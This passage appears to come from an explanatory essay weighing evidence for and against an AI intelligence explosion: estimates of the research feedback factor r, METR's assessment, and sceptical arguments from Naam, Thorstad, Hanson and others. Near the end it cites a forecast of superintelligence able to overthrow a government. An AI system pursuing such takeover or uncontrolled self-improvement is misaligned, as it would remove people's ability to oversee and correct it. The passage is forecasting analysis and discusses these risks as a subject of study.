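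Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months, using an average r of about 1.4. The time is this short partly because their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate of progress, the same r would give 23 months.

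All these values of r may also be wrong for reasons the ranges don't cover. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew quickly in the years the data come from, so some progress that looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers. In that case, r is too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Researchers also often measure effort by counting published authors, which could make r too high or too low.

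*Efficiency vs Capability* adds a further requirement. An explosion needs AI to improve in two ways at once:

- AI must take over a growing share of research tasks. Otherwise the tasks left to people hold everything back.
- AI must also do each task with less computation. Otherwise a fixed supply of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both must exceed 1. For taking over tasks, the estimate is 3.45, largely because METR's time horizons have grown so fast. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. For efficiency, the estimate is 1.07, as shown in the table. The efficiency of AI models grew about 2.5-fold each year, only slightly faster than research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold.

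The study then drew its inputs at random from the published ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of cases. This figure isn't the probability of an explosion, as the study cautions, partly because the model leaves out any shortage of computers for experiments. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from a single quantity, how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this quantity differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing their data.

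Davidson argues that if extra AI labour didn't cause the recent speed-up, as sceptics suspect, then ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which suggests a higher r. Sceptics can reply that reinforcement learning provided an unusually large but temporary supply of easy gains, which would explain the faster pace without making later gains any easier.

A high r would produce a singularity in the strict mathematical sense only if the generation time also shrank towards zero. If every round of improvement takes at least a day, there are at most 365 rounds in a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop would by default produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

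### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks that impressive-looking gains in AI have sharply diminishing effects on real research, and that companies already need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to maintain the current pace.

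In a simple model of a loop that weak, each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large. A fifth, plus a fifth of a fifth, and so on, adds up to a quarter. Feedback would then add between 11% and 25% to progress from other sources without running away, much as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains.

Naam's September essay rested partly on the premise that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later. If AI caused most of the doubling in pace, that is hard to reconcile with feedback that adds only a quarter. Chan and colleagues also place the threshold much closer, and think the newest systems are probably approaching it but have not reached it yet. Naam's point about resources still holds, though, and it is part of Cotra's argument too, since she expects that AI's uplift will have to keep growing just to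 maintain the faster pace.

The reply to Naam depends on METR's evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that an intelligence explosion is one of the promises behind the AI boom. This is a reason to want the missing data, though it doesn't make METR's judgment wrong. The forecasters are also less independent than they look. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the METR assessment prompted many of them to reconsider their dates, so an error in it would affect all of those who did.

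Other sceptics expect faster progress but not a runaway. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies, but argued that self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff. METR's measurements so far roughly match this view.

An older objection is that nobody has shown that greater intelligence makes designing machines easier at the rate a singularity would require. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time T it is about T·log T. Between times 10 and 100, it would rise about 20-fold, compared with tenfold if it grew in proportion to time. The post concludes that the burden of proof is on believers in a singularity.

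The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of this case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, and that its philosophical defenders have mostly assumed the necessary growth rates. He doubts those rates because ideas get harder to find, progress faces bottlenecks and physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

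Ord's work suggests a partial reply to the comparison with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on the scale, and the only one that matters for an explosion is how much useful research AI can do. Estimates of r are attempts to measure that directly, so they are the right kind of answer to Thorstad. But they are so close to 1, and their ranges so wide, that they don't meet the standard of evidence he asks for.

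History also gives some reason for doubt. In *Fund UberTool?*, Robin Hanson argues that when groups of tools help improve each other, these "storms" of improvement usually run out quickly. He thinks at most three in human history changed the world economy's growth rate much. Chan and colleagues agree that such loops are common, citing computer chips that run the software used to design better chips. They think AI may be different because it can take over a growing share of the work, whereas earlier tools left most of it to people. That difference is real, but it becomes decisive only when very little of the work still needs people.

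### Slow uptake outside AI companies

Even a successful explosion in AI research might change the rest of the world slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that superhuman AI would still have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators. Some critics go further and argue that AI can't learn to solve real-world problems well from inside a data centre, because it would encounter them only through slow contact with the world.

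The usual reply is that AI research depends little on the wider economy. Models can improve for a long time before factories, hospitals or government offices use them, so normal productivity figures are weak evidence against an explosion that has just begun. However, AI companies pay for their computers with money from customers and investors. If businesses were slow to adopt AI, the companies might struggle to buy enough computers, which would worsen any bottleneck in experiments.

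The forecasters are closer to each other than their arguments suggest. Christiano had expected gradual change when he made the Olympiad wager, but now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows it down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, put it at about 20%. Both said that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he takes seriously both an explosion within about two years and a wait of 14 years or more.
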